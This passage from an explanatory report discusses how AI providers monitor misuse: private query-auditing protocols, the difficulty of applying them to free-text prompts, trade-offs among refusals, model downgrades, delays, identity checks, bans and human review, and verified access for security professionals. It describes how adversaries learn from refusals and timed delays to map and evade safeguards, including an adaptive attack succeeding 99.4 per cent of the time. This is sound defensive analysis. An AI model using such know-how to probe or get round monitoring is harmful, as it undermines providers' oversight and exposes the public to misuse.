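3. The user decrypts the result and divides by the difference to recover the secret.
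4. The user receives the answer to the query with all the secrets added to it, and subtracts them.

Suppose the user asked about record 4 earlier and now asks about record 7. If the secret is 50, the user receives $(7-4)\times50=150$ and divides by 3 to recover it. If the user asks about record 4 again, they receive $(4-4)\times50=0$ and can't recover the secret they need to read the answer. The server never learns which records the user asked for or whether the query broke the rule.

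This privacy takes a lot of computation. With ten records per query, the server has to prepare 100,000 encrypted products after 1,000 earlier queries. Another of Jagannathan and Wright's protocols keeps communication from growing with the number of past queries, but the server's work still grows with the size of the database. The rule is also stricter than the overlap limit that Denning and Schlorer dismissed as impractical, although Jagannathan and Wright say their protocols can be extended to allow some overlap.

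Free text is much harder to process this way. Subtracting a record number from itself always gives zero, but two prompts for the same information may share no words. The system would have to compare the meanings of encrypted prompts and then judge whether the combination was dangerous, which current monitors do with a language model. The provider would also have to run the main model on encrypted text, because otherwise it would read each prompt to answer it. Even then, an adversary could get an empty history by opening a new account, and investigators could not follow up a forbidden query because the provider could not tell that anyone had made one.

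### Choosing a response

After the second review in the earlier example, about 23 harmless conversations remained for every harmful one. Responding to all of them in the same way makes sense only if it prevents more harm in the one harmful conversation than it causes in the 23 harmless ones. Delaying an answer could easily meet this test, but banning 23 honest customers to remove one adversary usually would not, particularly if the adversary can open another account.

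| Response | Cost to an honest user | What an adversary learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A lost answer | Which request the safeguard blocks |
| Weaker model | A worse answer | The same, if the switch is noticeable |
| Delay | Waiting time | That the request may be under review |
| Identity check | Less privacy, or no access without documents | That the account is suspect, unless everyone is checked |
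| Ban | Loss of the service | That the provider has found this account |
| Human review | Less privacy | Nothing until the provider acts |

Refusals inconvenience honest users only slightly, but an adversary can learn a lot from them. In the experiments on unlinkable accounts, a program that learned only from which requests were allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for an attacker that did not adapt.

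Passing a risky request to a weaker model gives an honest user at least some help and limits an adversary to what that model can provide. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*, Fable 5 can pass certain risky requests to the older Opus 4.8. A provider could switch models secretly to reveal less to an adversary, but an honest customer might then rely on a worse answer without knowing it.

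A short delay gives the second review time to finish before the model answers. Delaying 1.47 million harmless conversations a day by 30 seconds each would add about 12,000 hours of waiting in total, though little for any one person. But if the provider delays only suspicious requests, an adversary can measure the delay to learn which requests raised suspicion, much as they could from refusals.

Identity checks make it harder to run thousands of accounts, since the adversary needs a separate identity for each. They do little against someone who has stolen an honest customer's access key. Checking everyone avoids revealing who is under suspicion, but every honest user loses some privacy.

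Human review reveals nothing to the adversary while it is under way, and reviewers can use evidence that a model lacks. It makes most sense before a ban, when a mistake would be serious and there are few enough cases for people to read. However, the adversary may still get answers during the review.

Whichever of these responses a provider chooses, many of its mistakes would affect security professionals, so it can verify some of these professionals in advance. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 privately to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its most capable models so they can secure their software. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, but Forrester reports that Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted.

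Verified access can also make monitoring of other users more accurate. Suppose that verified professionals account for 60 per cent of the 14,700 false alarms left after the second review, and for none of the 630 harmful conversations. If the provider handles their traffic separately, 5,880 false alarms remain, and the share of flags that are correct rises from about 4 to about 10 per cent.

A programme for selected organisations does not help independent safety researchers, who may test a model's safeguards from an ordinary account and produce the same run of refusals as an adversary. A provider could register a researcher's project in advance and allow the tests it covers. But adversaries would have more reason to steal an account with fewer safeguards, so the provider would still have to monitor the researcher's account and check with the researcher if its use departed from the project.
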